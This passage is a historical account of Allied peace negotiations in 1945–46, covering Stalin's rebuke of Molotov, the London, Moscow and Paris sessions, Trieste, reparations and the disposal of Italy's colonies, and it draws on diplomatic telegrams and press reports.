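Byrnes was trying to solve a commitment problem. An American assurance about Germany meant little if the next Congress could ignore it, and a treaty would be harder to ignore. Molotov called the idea very interesting and advised Stalin to support it, without showing too much enthusiasm, if the Americans moved towards the Soviet position on the Balkans.

Stalin saw four motives behind the offer. He thought Byrnes wanted to distract the Soviets from the Far East, where America was becoming Japan's friend, and to get formal Soviet consent to an American role in Europe equal to their own. He also thought Byrnes wanted to devalue the Soviet Union's existing alliances with European states and remove the reason for new ones with Romania and Finland. Since Stalin could hardly reject a pact against Germany outright, he told Molotov to demand a pact against Japan first. Pechatnov doubts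 that Stalin expected to get both.

Stalin was right that the treaty would have given the United States a permanent say in Europe, and he disliked it for that reason. But without that say, the promise would not have been believable, because a guarantor with no standing in Europe could not have stopped Germany from rearming.

Pechatnov argues that Stalin expected the Americans to leave Europe soon and was unwilling to withdraw his troops from Germany in return for its disarmament. The first claim fits Stalin's telegram well. The second is more of a guess, because neither Bohlen's notes nor Stalin's list of motives mentions withdrawing troops. When Byrnes brought the proposal back in Paris in April 1946, Bevin and Bidault supported him, and the Soviets were as evasive as before.

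### Stalin's rebuke

Molotov had mentioned in his cheerful report of 19 September that the French and Chinese were following the Americans closely. Stalin noticed this and, through Vyshinsky, told Molotov to note that France and China were taking part in discussions of the treaties with Finland and the Balkan states. Molotov replied that he had not thought the matter significant and that Bevin and Byrnes had insisted on it.

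He may already have been trying to repair the damage on 20 September. At the end of the argument about Finland, he reminded his colleagues that they had departed "somewhat" from the Potsdam terms. He said that a committee of his and Bevin's governments should finish the treaty, since only the two of them had spoken about it. Bevin refused because the other treaties might then be handled the same way.

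On 21 September Stalin lost patience. In a message that Vyshinsky sent as an instruction from the highest quarters, Stalin addressed Molotov with the formal Russian "you" instead of the familiar one. He wrote that when only the United States and Britain had opposed the Soviet Union, neither had talked about majorities and minorities. Now, with Molotov's "connivance", they had brought in the Chinese and the French, which let Byrnes raise the issue. Molotov answered that he had committed "a grave oversight" and would insist on ending the joint sessions at once.

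The next morning Molotov told Byrnes and Bevin that all of them had violated the Potsdam agreement and that he could not go on discussing the treaties under the current procedure. Bevin replied that they had all agreed to this procedure. That afternoon, with Molotov in the chair, the Council postponed all discussion of the treaties, according to the State Department's *Record of Decisions of the Seventeenth Meeting* (1945). It went on with other business, and Bevin and Molotov promised to withdraw their troops from Iran within six months of Japan's surrender.

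### Appealing to the wrong man

Byrnes and Bevin thought Molotov was being obstinate and Stalin might be reasonable, so Truman and Attlee wrote to Stalin. Molotov told Stalin that Truman's message "smacks a bit of panic".

Stalin replied to Truman as if Molotov had acted on his own initiative. In the reply, which the State Department published as *The Chairman of the Council of People's Commissars of the Soviet Union* (1945), he wrote that he had heard from Molotov and that Molotov was only following the Potsdam decision. He denied that anyone at Potsdam had agreed to let non-signatories discuss the treaties without voting. He made a better argument to Attlee, who passed it on to Washington in *The British Prime Minister (Attlee) to President Truman* (1945). Stalin wrote that the real question was whether foreign ministers could waive what their leaders had decided, and that if they could,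 the Potsdam decisions would be worthless.

On 26 September Molotov said that Byrnes accepted his reading of the Potsdam text but was relying on a different understanding that had never gone into it. According to Bohlen's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that day (1945), Byrnes said this was correct. Bevin would not concede as much, saying that he could no more throw over Attlee than Molotov could throw over Stalin. The appeal to the leaders had made a compromise harder, because each minister now had a written ruling from above that he could not contradict.

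On 27 September, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945), Byrnes offered to accept the narrow Soviet procedure if the Council also agreed to call a wider peace conference that included France, China and the other states that had fought. Molotov liked the first part and wanted to settle it separately, but Byrnes insisted that it was a single proposal. Molotov then questioned what interest Haiti and Nicaragua could have in these treaties, and said he would have to consult his government.

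On the same day Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing. "The Allies are pressing on you to break your will," he wrote, and Molotov should show "complete adamancy" even if the Americans offered concessions in the hope of getting some in return. In Stalin's view, Byrnes would be responsible if the conference failed.

Molotov agreed that failure was better than giving Byrnes anything substantial, but he also proposed terms for success. Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov*, wrote on 28 September that the Soviets should make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, and that a successful session would then be to the Soviets' advantage. This was as close as he came to arguing with Stalin. Byrnes and Bevin had tried to bypass Molotov by appealing to Stalin, who was forbidding the kind of bargain Molotov was looking for.

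They had some warning of this, because Molotov had told them that he was acting on instructions from his government. They overlooked the remark, and Stalin later held it against Molotov.

### The end of the session

On 30 September, in the last days of the conference, Bevin said that going back on agreed decisions was very close to Hitler's method. Molotov reported to Stalin that he had headed for the door and stayed only when Bevin made excuses. The London papers heard a different version, repeated in New Zealand by the Timaru Herald's *Foreign Ministers' Council* (1945), in which Molotov threatened to leave but Bevin walked out.

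On 1 October Molotov called on Archibald Clark Kerr, the British ambassador to Moscow, who made him an eight-point offer on Bevin's behalf. Britain would send somebody new to look at Romania and Bulgaria, and recognise their governments if the report was favourable. In return, France would have full voting rights on the peace treaties. In a second *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1945), Molotov told Stalin he had rejected this. He believed Byrnes and Bevin wanted to wreck the session and blame him for it. Stalin told him to take it easy, because only the others would lose.

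By then the ministers were arguing about how to record what they had already agreed. Molotov wanted four protocols, with five signatures on general questions, four on Italy, three on Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and two on Finland. The others accepted that, but he would not sign any protocol unless the Council struck the decision of 11 September from its record, which they refused to do. Bevin and Byrnes offered to add a note that the Soviet government considered the decision a breach of the Potsdam agreement, but Molotov rejected the offer.

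On the evening of 2 October, according to the *Timaru Herald*, Wang asked the other ministers whether they agreed to meet again the next day, and then whether they agreed to meet again that night. Nobody spoke either time. The Council announced in one line that it had decided to end its session, and issued no communiqué summarising its work. One would have been hard to write, because the secretaries still disagreed on eight points about what the Council had decided.

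Molotov then told reporters that there had been no decision on 11 September. "Tell me by whom it was signed," he said, according to *Foreign Ministers*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. A week earlier he had circulated a written proposal to reverse that decision.

Evatt cabled home that night that there was "no real reason to be pessimistic" (Evatt 1945, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Australia wanted to take part in a wider conference, and he thought the great powers' failure had strengthened the case for one.

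### Was procedure a pretext?

Byrnes believed that Molotov was using procedure as an excuse to break up a conference that was not going his way, and many historians have agreed with him. The timing is suspicious, because Molotov changed his position the morning after the quarrel over Romania, as a member of Parliament pointed out to Bevin. By 13 September, eight days before he rebuked Molotov, Stalin was ready for the session to fail. On 27 September Molotov told Byrnes that he could not give an immediate answer on procedure while the Americans refused to discuss Japan.

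The private telegrams are harder to reconcile with a pretext. Stalin had no need to pretend to Molotov, yet he treated the presence of France and China as a serious mistake and never suggested it was a useful excuse. His own foreign ministry had told its diplomats after Potsdam that the clause kept the number of partners to "a sufficient minimum". Pechatnov allows that Stalin may have hidden his real purpose even from Molotov so that Molotov would fight harder over procedure. That can't be ruled out, but it would mean Stalin deceived the one person who had to carry out the plan.

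Stalin had reason to care about the French and Chinese ministers even though they had no vote and, as Molotov had told him on 19 September, could not outvote the Soviet side. A Soviet minister who holds out against Britain and America is one of three parties to a disagreement and can hope to divide the other two, but one who holds out against four colleagues looks like the obstacle. Molotov felt this himself, and at a private dinner on 21 September he complained to Bidault that France was not supporting him.

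Stalin seems to have meant what he said about procedure, but he would probably have given way on it in return for the right concession. Molotov named one on 2 October, when he told Stalin that letting France into the Balkan treaties was unacceptable unless Britain and the United States promised to recognise the Romanian and Bulgarian governments soon after their elections.

### Waiting for Byrnes

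Stalin showed his displeasure after the London meeting but remained open to cooperation. He recalled the Soviet representative from Japan and cancelled Marshal Zhukov's visit to the United States, citing illness, although Zhukov went to the theatre that evening. But he accepted Truman's proposal that both armies leave Czechoslovakia at the same time, and in November Molotov said publicly that the allies had had such difficulties during the war too.

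The American embassy in Moscow advised Washington to let the Russians "stew for a while" and make the first move. Byrnes instead proposed that the American, British and Soviet ministers meet in Moscow, without France or China, and he did so before consulting the British. The American ambassador in London reported that Bevin and the cabinet "deeply resented" it. Byrnes still thought Molotov was the problem and that in Moscow he could get past him to Stalin.

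Stalin spent the autumn of 1945 punishing Molotov for being too soft. He was on holiday by the Black Sea, reading foreign press reports that he was ill and that Molotov might succeed him. In early November he found that Molotov had tentatively accepted an American voting plan for a commission on Japan, under which a majority that included the United States could outvote the Soviet Union. Stalin insisted on unanimity and accused Molotov of presenting himself as more liberal than his own government. A few days later he objected that Molotov had allowed *Pravda* to print a speech in which Churchill praised Stalin. Stalin thought such praise made Soviet officials servile towards foreigners.

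Then Molotov relaxed the censorship of foreign correspondents, and more stories appeared about Stalin's health and Molotov's importance. On 6 December Stalin cabled three other members of the leadership, Malenkov, Beria and Mikoyan, that he could no longer consider such a man his first deputy. He told them to read the message to Molotov but not to hand it over. They reported that Molotov had "shed some tears" and had said it was unfair to distrust him politically. They had also reminded him that his conduct in London had made foreigners think he favoured concessions and Stalin was the intransigent one. Byrnes, however, had concluded that Molotov was the intransigent one and that Stalin favoured concessions.

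Molotov sent an abject letter the next day, and on 9 December Stalin let him off with a lecture. Stalin wrote that Soviet "tenacity" had made the Americans and British retreat, since they were now coming to Moscow without China and France. He added that with such partners it was useless to give in to intimidation or show uncertainty.

### The Moscow bargain

The three ministers met in Moscow from 16 to 26 December. They had more to trade than in London, because each side could now complain about the other's troops in several countries. Before the meeting, Molotov suggested to Stalin that the Soviets should refuse to discuss Iran if Byrnes and Bevin would not discuss American troops in China and British troops in Greece (*Note from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs, V.M. Molotov*, 1945).

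*From the diary of the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (Molotov, 1945) records Bevin's visit to Molotov on 18 December. Molotov said the British were the landlords of Greece. Bevin replied that the Russians were then the landlords of Bulgaria. Molotov argued that the two could not be compared, since Greece was an ally and Bulgaria was a defeated enemy, which Soviet troops occupied under an armistice Britain had signed. Neither persuaded the other, but Bevin said frankly which places made the British nervous, and both men thought the talk useful.

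The meeting settled the main questions that had stopped the Council in London:

| Question | Positions in London | Result in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts each treaty | The West wanted all five ministers to take part in the discussions; the Soviets wanted only the signatories of the surrender terms | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and France draft the Italian treaty; the Big Three draft the Romanian, Bulgarian and Hungarian treaties; Britain and the Soviet Union draft the Finnish one |
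| A wider conference | Byrnes insisted on it; Molotov would not commit himself | States that fought in Europe discuss the drafts and recommend changes, but the drafting powers write the final texts |
| Romania and Bulgaria | The Soviets wanted recognition of both governments; the Americans and British wanted new governments first | Each government is to add two opposition figures, which opens the way to recognition |
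| Japan | The Soviets wanted a control council; the Americans refused to discuss it | The Soviet Union joins a Far Eastern Commission and an Allied Council, but MacArthur keeps running the occupation |

The first two results are very close to what Byrnes had offered on 27 September, when he proposed to accept the narrow procedure in exchange for a wider conference. The Moscow agreement added something on the Balkans and Japan, which the September offer had lacked. This is the best evidence that procedure alone did not break up the London session. In the spring of 1946 the Soviets went further and let France join the discussion of the Balkan treaties. Stalin had wanted France out when its presence strengthened the case against Romania and Bulgaria, but he minded it much less once the Western powers had moved towards recognising their governments.

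The Western governments gave up the most on the Balkans. They had demanded representative governments but settled for a few extra ministers, who could not change who held power. Molotov told Soviet missions abroad that the "small concessions" would strengthen the existing governments and allow Britain and the United States to recognise them. Byrnes and Bevin also abandoned the principle they had defended in London, that the Big Three should not exclude France and China from the drafting.

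In return, the Soviets accepted a wider conference than they wanted, where most of the delegations would probably side with the West. They also agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the United States, Britain and Canada had proposed. They got seats on two Allied bodies for Japan but very little power there, roughly what the Americans got in Romania and Bulgaria. On the whole, each side kept control of the countries its army occupied and gave the other a small share of influence there. Soviet leaders thought they had got the better deal, and they were right about the Balkans.

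Truman seems to have thought so too. When Byrnes came home, Truman blamed him for conceding too much, acting on his own authority and failing to keep the President informed. By Truman's later account, he told Byrnes that he was tired of "babying the Soviets". Pechatnov sees this as almost a mirror image of Stalin's treatment of Molotov. Both leaders had accused their foreign ministers of being too independent and too generous. But Stalin had disciplined Molotov before the Moscow meeting and was satisfied with the result, whereas Truman objected to an agreement that Byrnes had already made. The Americans soon began to back away from parts of it, first those concerning Japan.

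## How five peace treaties were agreed in 1946

The foreign ministers met again in Paris on 25 April 1946 with less goodwill than they had brought to London. In March Churchill had spoken at Fulton, Missouri, of an "iron curtain" across Europe, and afterwards the allies had quarrelled publicly over Iran in the Security Council. According to Pechatnov, each side by then saw the other as its main enemy. Yet the American, British, Soviet and French delegations finished all five treaties by 6 December.

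The ministers were better prepared this time. Their deputies had met more than fifty times since January, and the Office of the Historian counts 42 formal and 15 informal meetings of the ministers themselves in Paris. According to the US State Department's *United States Delegation Record, Council of Foreign Ministers, Second Session, Seventeenth Meeting* (1946), on 14 May Bidault listed the important questions still open: what Italy should pay, what would happen to its colonies, where its border with Yugoslavia should run, and who should have the Dodecanese, a group of Greek islands under Italian rule.

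Both sides also wanted to finish. Before the second part of the session, in June, the American ambassador in Moscow cabled that the Soviet delegation was pessimistic but "quite as anxious as we to avoid a complete break-up". The French also wanted to avoid one. Bidault told his Western colleagues that he could not take a very strong line while France was so weak, and he twice mentioned the possibility of Cossacks on the Place de la Concorde. His caution helped the talks because it led him to keep offering proposals that neither side had made.

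### Trieste

The border question was the hardest because it included Trieste, a port at the head of the Adriatic. Most people in the city were Italian, while the surrounding countryside was mostly Slovene or Croat. British and American troops held the city, and Yugoslav troops held a neighbouring zone. The allies had drawn the line between the two zones in June 1945 and stated that it did not prejudge the border.

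Italy and Yugoslavia each swore not to sign any treaty that denied them Trieste, according to Time's *Obstacle Race*. In May, Byrnes and Bevin dropped their own proposed borders and accepted a French one, which would have given Yugoslavia about 2,000 square miles but left Trieste to Italy. Molotov continued to support a border that would have put 500,000 Italians in Yugoslavia.

At dinner on 5 May, Molotov offered Byrnes a trade in which Yugoslavia would get Trieste and drop its claim to reparations from Italy. Byrnes refused, and Molotov and Vyshinsky then accused the United States of imperialist expansion. Bohlen, who was there, thought they did this because the Americans would not deal over Trieste. Pechatnov found another reason in Stalin's archive. Byrnes had earlier asked Molotov whether Soviet policy sought security or expansion, and Stalin had reprimanded Molotov for defending himself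 when he should have attacked. Molotov was making up for that mistake, so the Americans could learn little from the outburst about how far he would bargain.

Byrnes and Molotov dined together again on 21 June, and Bohlen recorded both sides' arguments. Byrnes said the United States could never agree to put several hundred thousand Italians under Yugoslav rule, and he mentioned the feelings of Italian Americans. Molotov and Vyshinsky answered that the region as a whole was mostly Slav. They argued that Slav peasants were its permanent population, while the Italians in the cities were traders and capitalists without deep roots. Above all, they said, the Soviet Union could not offend its Yugoslav ally. Molotov said his government could accept only a solution that gave Trieste to Yugoslavia.

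Bidault had suggested putting the city under international administration. Molotov said this would leave it "suspended between Heaven and earth". Byrnes did not like the idea either, but was prepared to study it if it offered a chance of agreement. He ended by saying it was Molotov's turn to propose something.

Molotov reported to Stalin that he had thought it too early to show his hand and had pressed Byrnes for more concessions. Stalin disagreed. On 23 June he telegraphed that they must not derail the conference over Trieste, and that the Allies apparently would not give it to Yugoslavia. If the other issues could be settled, including Bulgaria, whose government the West still had not recognised, Molotov was to offer three arrangements in order:

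| Stalin's order | Who would govern Trieste | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yugoslavia, under the supervision of the four powers | Memel, a mostly German port that Lithuania had governed under international guarantees | Byrnes resisted it |
| Second | Italy and Yugoslavia jointly, with an international port | A plan by Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian Communist leader | The Western ministers rejected it |
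| Last resort | Neither country | Danzig, a free city under League of Nations protection between the wars | The ministers agreed on a version of it on 3 July |

In every case, Yugoslavia's border was to run along the French line or west of it.

Stalin had been preparing to retreat for some time. On 27 May he had hinted to Tito, the Yugoslav leader, that Yugoslavia might not get the city. When Molotov told Byrnes almost a month later that Yugoslavia must have it, he was overstating the Soviet position.

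According to Time's account of the following week, Byrnes turned down joint rule, and Molotov asked why he did not simply say that no compromise was possible. Byrnes replied that he had accepted several compromises and could not see that Molotov had made any. Molotov then gave way on several smaller matters. He agreed that Austria should get only minor changes to its border with Italy, and that France should have Tenda and Briga, two small Italian districts. When Byrnes asked about the Dodecanese, Molotov agreed to give the islands to Greece before the interpreter had finished translating, and Byrnes said he needed a moment to catch his breath.

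Byrnes had set 28 June as the deadline for clearing the agenda. When that day came and Trieste was still unsettled, he demanded that the wider peace conference meet on 20 July whether or not the ministers had agreed. Looking at Molotov, he said it was now clear who was exercising the veto. Bidault proposed that the four powers, the United Nations, Italy and Yugoslavia govern Trieste jointly for ten years. None of the ministers liked the plan, including Bidault himself, but they agreed to study it.

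On 1 July Molotov agreed that the French line would be Yugoslavia's border, that Trieste would be international, and that Italy would hold the rest, according to a telegram by Lincoln (1946), the American delegation's military adviser. Two days later the ministers agreed to create a Free Territory of Trieste.

The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1946) credited Bidault with starting the move towards agreement. His plan may have helped Molotov change position without seeming to surrender to Byrnes, but Stalin had authorised the result several days earlier. The agreement matched the last item on Stalin's list and the least favourable border he would accept. Since Byrnes had already said he would consider an international Trieste, a compromise was probably possible by 23 June. It took ten more days because neither side would reveal the least it would accept.

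Neither side could easily improve on the default outcome, in which the troops stayed where they were. Lincoln reported that Byrnes thought moving an American combat team was not worthwhile, because the Yugoslavs might respond in their own zone with moves the Americans could not match. The Yugoslavs disliked the compromise so much that in September they threatened to walk out of the peace conference. Molotov told Stalin that if they did, Western troops might stay in Trieste and "we would be much worse off". The Soviet leaders persuaded the Yugoslavs to remain.

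### Eleven votes or fourteen

Byrnes was the keenest on a peace conference, so Molotov made Soviet consent to it conditional on a promise that the Soviet Union would get $100 million from Italy. He told Stalin he was ready to let the Paris session break up over this, because the others would look bad if they refused such a modest claim. He didn't think they would refuse, and they didn't.

Twenty-one states met in Paris on 29 July, but under the Moscow agreement they could only recommend changes. Byrnes told them the United States would stand by what it had already agreed in the Council, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Clash Between Molotov and Evatt*. The delegates still argued until 9 August about how many votes a recommendation should need.

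The Council had suggested that recommendations should need two thirds of the votes, or 14 of 21. Evatt, again the leading critic of the great powers' rules, wanted a simple majority of 11. The Soviet Union could rely on the votes of Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. Under the two-thirds rule, these six could block a recommendation if two other states joined them or abstained. Under a simple majority, they would need five other states to do so.

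New Zealand's delegates argued for requiring eleven votes rather than fourteen. The four drafting powers had promised to defend every clause they had agreed on, so the votes to change one would have to come from the other seventeen states. Eleven votes would already be almost two thirds of those states, and fourteen would be more than four fifths.

Molotov objected that eleven delegations should not be able to impose a proposal on the other ten, according to *Paris Peace Debates*, another newspaper report. A recommendation could not impose anything, but he had reason to worry. The votes were public, so a minister who later blocked what most of the allies had asked for would look undemocratic.

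The British suggested a compromise, which the Australian Delegation (1946) reported home by cable on 6 August. The conference would make two classes of recommendation, one backed by two thirds of the votes and one by more than half. The Soviet Union and its supporters then moved that any change to the voting rule should itself need two thirds, according to a second cable from the Australian Delegation (1946). The conference still adopted the British proposal. The US State Department's *Draft Rules of Procedure, Prepared by the Commission on Procedure* show that both classes were to go to the Council "for their consideration", and the Council did not have to accept either.

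The West usually had a majority on matters the four powers had left open. A *Pravda* correspondent wrote privately to his editor that whenever Byrnes gave a command, fifteen hands went up automatically. This was unfair to some of the fifteen, who did not always vote together.

For example, the conference agreed by a majority of at least two thirds that Bulgaria should pay Greece and Yugoslavia for only part of the damage it had done, since it had later changed sides and fought Germany. The agreed text left the amount blank, according to the US State Department's *Record of Recommendations by the Conference on the Draft Peace Treaty*. A simple majority then filled in 125 million dollars, to be divided equally over six years.

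That figure had only narrowly passed in committee. *Balkans Economic Debate Ends in a Deadlock*, a newspaper report, says the committee rejected a Greek proposal for about 160 million dollars by 13 votes to 1, rejected a Yugoslav one for 25 million, and adopted 125 million by seven votes to six. The United States voted with the Soviet group against the 125 million, and France abstained. The report gives the amounts in pounds, which were then worth about four dollars each.

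The US State Department's record of the debate contains good arguments for a lower sum. One speaker said that Italy and Germany had done most of the damage in the part of Greece that Bulgaria later occupied. He called the Greek estimates highly exaggerated and pointed out that Bulgarians were already poor.

The conference ended on 15 October. The day before, Molotov told it that the Soviet Union would reject some of its recommendations even though two thirds of the delegates had voted for them.

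### What moved Molotov?

The Council met in New York on 4 November and went through the recommendations article by article. It soon deadlocked over Trieste again. The Western ministers wanted the Free Territory to have a governor strong enough to resist Yugoslav pressure, and they were reluctant to withdraw their troops. On 21 November Molotov demanded that the troops leave within three months of the treaty taking effect, according to *Control of Trieste*, a newspaper report from New York. In the last days of the month, he began to make one concession after another.

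Byrnes believed that he had caused this. In his memoir *Speaking Frankly*, he described telling Molotov that the United States would abandon the treaties if they could not agree. He and his advisers remembered Molotov stuttering in reply. Byrnes wrote the memoir partly from his own shorthand notes, according to Time's *The Classic Tune*. He probably did make the threat, since the American delegation was openly wondering at the time whether to go on meeting.

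According to Soviet documents, Byrnes assured Molotov on 25 November that American and British troops would not stay in Trieste much longer and made some small concessions, while Molotov urged him to speed up the talks. Stalin cabled Molotov the next day that the conversation had left "a good impression" and advised him to make "all possible concessions to Byrnes" so that they could finally be done with the treaties. Molotov made his concessions after this cable. Pechatnov adds that the American record of the conversation gives little support to the story of an ultimatum, and that the Soviet record gives even less.

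This is strong evidence against Byrnes's version, though Molotov might have played down a threat when he reported to Stalin. It also seems unlikely that Stalin would have said an ultimatum made a good impression. The conversation may still have mattered, because Stalin gave his order straight after it, perhaps in response to Byrnes's promise about the troops. In that case, Byrnes did move the Soviets that day, though not in the way he claimed.

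Stalin did not explain his sudden hurry, beyond saying that the treaties were now of particular importance to the Soviet state. Pechatnov thinks he had achieved his main goals and wanted to secure the results of the war. The Soviet Union had a famine that year, and by the end of September Stalin had stopped pressuring Turkey after firm American and British resistance. Time's *Nice* similarly argued at the time that Soviet aggressiveness had been losing Moscow public goodwill and no longer gained enough to justify the loss.

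Even after Stalin's order, Molotov kept asking for more money for Yugoslavia and Albania, and for a better share of the Italian navy. The experts had divided the ships into three groups of roughly equal value, but group C included the modern battleship *Vittorio Veneto*, which everybody wanted. Molotov suggested drawing lots, but the others refused. Stalin told him the Soviet Union could accept group B.

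### Who paid, and how much

The day after Stalin's cable, Molotov complained to him that the Yugoslavs had "played fools" over Bulgaria's reparations. Molotov had been instructed to propose that Bulgaria pay 45 million dollars, with 30 million for Yugoslavia and 15 million for Greece. But the Yugoslavs, without warning Moscow, had asked for only 16 million, and he could hardly demand more for them than they wanted. He asked Stalin to let him offer Greece up to 25 million and Yugoslavia the same or less.

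He also saw that the British and Americans would find it awkward to accept a figure far below the 125 million the conference had recommended. The recommendation was not binding and had failed to win two thirds of the votes, but it still made a low settlement harder to reach.

The ministers got round the difficulty by considering Italy and Bulgaria together. At the beginning of December they decided that Greece and Yugoslavia should each receive at most 150 million dollars from the two countries combined, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Drafting Peace Treaties* (1946). They could then take money off Bulgaria's bill and put some of it on Italy's. These are the amounts in millions of dollars:

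| Recipient | Italy: conference | Italy: treaty | Bulgaria: conference | Bulgaria: treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 100 | 125 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Greece | 100 | 105 | 62.5 | 45 |
| Soviet Union | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Ethiopia | 25 | 25 | – | – |
| Albania | 0 | 5 | – | – |
| **Total** | **325** | **360** | **125** | **70** |

Greece and Yugoslavia each ended up with 150 million, 12.5 million less than the conference had recommended. Bulgaria owed 55 million less and Italy 35 million more. Molotov had done well, since Bulgaria was in the Soviet sphere and the West was protecting Italy. *UNO Makes Progress*, a newspaper report of 6 December, describes the result as a victory for him that Byrnes accepted reluctantly, in return for several concessions on other points.

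The Soviet Foreign Ministry told its ambassadors in *Circular telegram by the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1946) that the Western game over Bulgaria had "failed completely". This was an exaggeration, since Bulgaria paid 25 million more than Molotov's instructions had allowed, and Greece got 20 million more from Bulgaria than the most he had asked permission to offer. He had also hoped to get Albania 25 million from Italy, or 10 million at worst.

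According to the same telegram, the Western powers had dropped some of the conference's recommendations and altered others until they suited Moscow. This was roughly what happened to the recommendations on Bulgaria that Moscow disliked most. The Council cut the reparations and left the border with Greece unchanged, although Greece had wanted some Bulgarian land. But many of the conference's votes had endorsed the Council's own drafts, so the smaller states had little to lose in New York.

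### What the treaties settled

The main terms were as follows:

| Treaty | Territory | Reparations, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Gives up its colonies; cedes the Dodecanese to Greece, most of Istria to Yugoslavia, and Tenda and Briga to France; loses Trieste to the Free Territory; keeps the South Tyrol | 360 |
| Romania | Recovers Northern Transylvania from Hungary; Bessarabia and Northern Bukovina stay Soviet | 300, to the Soviet Union |
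| Hungary | Returns to its borders of before 1938 and gives three villages near Bratislava to Czechoslovakia | 300, of which 200 to the Soviet Union and the rest to Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia |
| Bulgaria | Keeps Southern Dobruja, which it had gained from Romania in 1940 | 70 |
| Finland | Confirms its losses to the Soviet Union in 1940 and cedes Petsamo as well | 300, to the Soviet Union |

The treaties also limited the five countries' armed forces. Each government promised to respect human rights, prevent fascist organisations from re-forming and hand over suspected war criminals.

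On 13 December, Molotov reported to Stalin that all the essential clauses were acceptable (Molotov, *Molotov telegram to Stalin*, 1946). He regretted only the French line and the ships. The Soviet Union had secured written Western consent to its new borders with Romania and Finland, and most of the reparations from three of the five countries. It could also expect the West to recognise the governments it had installed. The United States recognised the Bulgarian government in October 1947, after the treaty had come into force.

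The Western powers got Italy back as a sovereign state with a government they liked, and kept Trieste out of Yugoslavia. They also got a date for the departure of some Soviet troops. The treaties took effect on 15 September 1947 and gave the Americans and British ninety days to leave Italy and the Soviets ninety days to leave Bulgaria. But the Soviet Union could keep as many troops in Hungary and Romania as it needed to maintain supply lines to its occupation zone in Austria. This exception would last until the four powers agreed on a treaty for Austria, which they had barely begun to discuss.

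## What the treaties left to be decided later

Besides the departure of Soviet troops from Hungary and Romania, the ministers put off other decisions in December 1946. They had not agreed on the future of Italy's African colonies or chosen a governor for Trieste. The five former enemies still had to apply for membership of the United Nations, and someone would have to judge any complaint that one of their governments had broken its promises on human rights.

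Each task had its own procedure:

| Task | Who had to agree | What happened if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's colonies | Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, within a year | The UN General Assembly made a recommendation, which the four had promised to accept |
| Governor of Trieste | Seven of the Security Council's eleven members, with no veto | The armies in Trieste went on governing their zones |
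| UN membership | The same seven, followed by two thirds of the General Assembly | The applicant stayed out |
| Human rights disputes | Both parties, since each had to name a member of a commission | No commission could meet |

### Italy's colonies

Italy gave up Libya, Eritrea and Italian Somaliland in Article 23 of its treaty. According to the English text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1948), the four powers had one year from the treaty's entry into force to decide together what to do with these colonies. Until then, they would "continue under their present administration". British officials ran all of them except the Fezzan, the desert in the south-west of Libya, which the French held.

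In a declaration attached to the treaty, the four powers agreed that if they failed, they would refer the matter to the General Assembly, where every UN member had one vote, and "accept the recommendation". Assembly recommendations, like those of the Paris conference, do not normally bind anyone, but this time the four governments had promised to carry one out before they knew what it would be.

During that year, any of the four could block a decision. They sent a commission to the colonies, and its reports were full of reservations, dissenting footnotes and alternative versions. On 15 September 1948, exactly a year after the treaty took effect, they handed the question to the Assembly.

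No single government could block a decision there, but a proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast. The twenty Latin American states, most of which wanted Italy to get something back, could therefore block almost any proposal if they voted together.

Bevin and Carlo Sforza, the Italian foreign minister, tried to win them over with a plan of their own. According to Country Studies, an American reference series, the plan would place Libya under UN trusteeship for ten years before independence. Italy would run Tripolitania, Britain Cyrenaica in the east, and France the Fezzan. NZPA's *United Nations Adopts Bevin-Sforza Agreement for Italian Colonies* reported that the Assembly's Political Committee adopted most of the plan on 13 May 1949 by 34 votes to 16, with seven abstentions. The committee rejected only one important part, which would have given western Eritrea to the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan.

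The plan had received thirty-four votes out of fifty, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. In the full Assembly a few days later, it fell one vote short. The whole scheme then collapsed, because the South American states had made their support for the rest of the plan depend on Italy's return to Tripolitania. Some delegates had disliked it from the start as a deal made outside the Assembly, although the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, denied that it was a horse-trade. The Assembly also rejected a Soviet draft, paragraph by paragraph.

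The UN General Assembly's resolution of 21 November 1949, *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies*, recommended that Libya become independent by 1 January 1952, that Italy govern Somaliland as a trustee for ten years, and that a commission of five countries look into Eritrea. No country voted against the section on Libya. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the whole resolution passed by 48 votes to 1, with nine abstentions, and Ethiopia, which wanted Eritrea, cast the only vote against it.

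A UN official, Adrian Pelt of the Netherlands, helped the Libyans write a constitution while Britain and France prepared to hand over power. Libya became independent on 24 December 1951, eight days before the deadline.

Eritrea fared much worse. In December 1950 the Assembly recommended a federation with Ethiopia, which began in 1952. Ethiopia abolished it ten years later, and Eritreans fought a war of independence that lasted until 1991. The four powers had promised to accept the Assembly's recommendation, but nobody had committed to defending the federation.

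### A governor for Trieste

For Trieste, the ministers chose a procedure that allowed a veto. The Security Council was to guarantee the Free Territory's independence and appoint its governor "after consultation with the Governments of Yugoslavia and Italy". The governor could not be a citizen of either country or of the Free Territory. On 12 December 1946 the four ministers promised to do their utmost to have a governor appointed by the time the treaty came into force.

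Until the governor took office, the British, American and Yugoslav commanders would go on running their zones. The deadline for their troops to leave also ran from his arrival, though Molotov had wanted it to run from the treaty's entry into force. The governor could use up to 5,000 troops from each country for 90 days. They then had another 45 days to leave, unless he told the Security Council that he still needed them. Without a governor, those 135 days never began, so a government could keep its soldiers in Trieste by objecting to the candidates.

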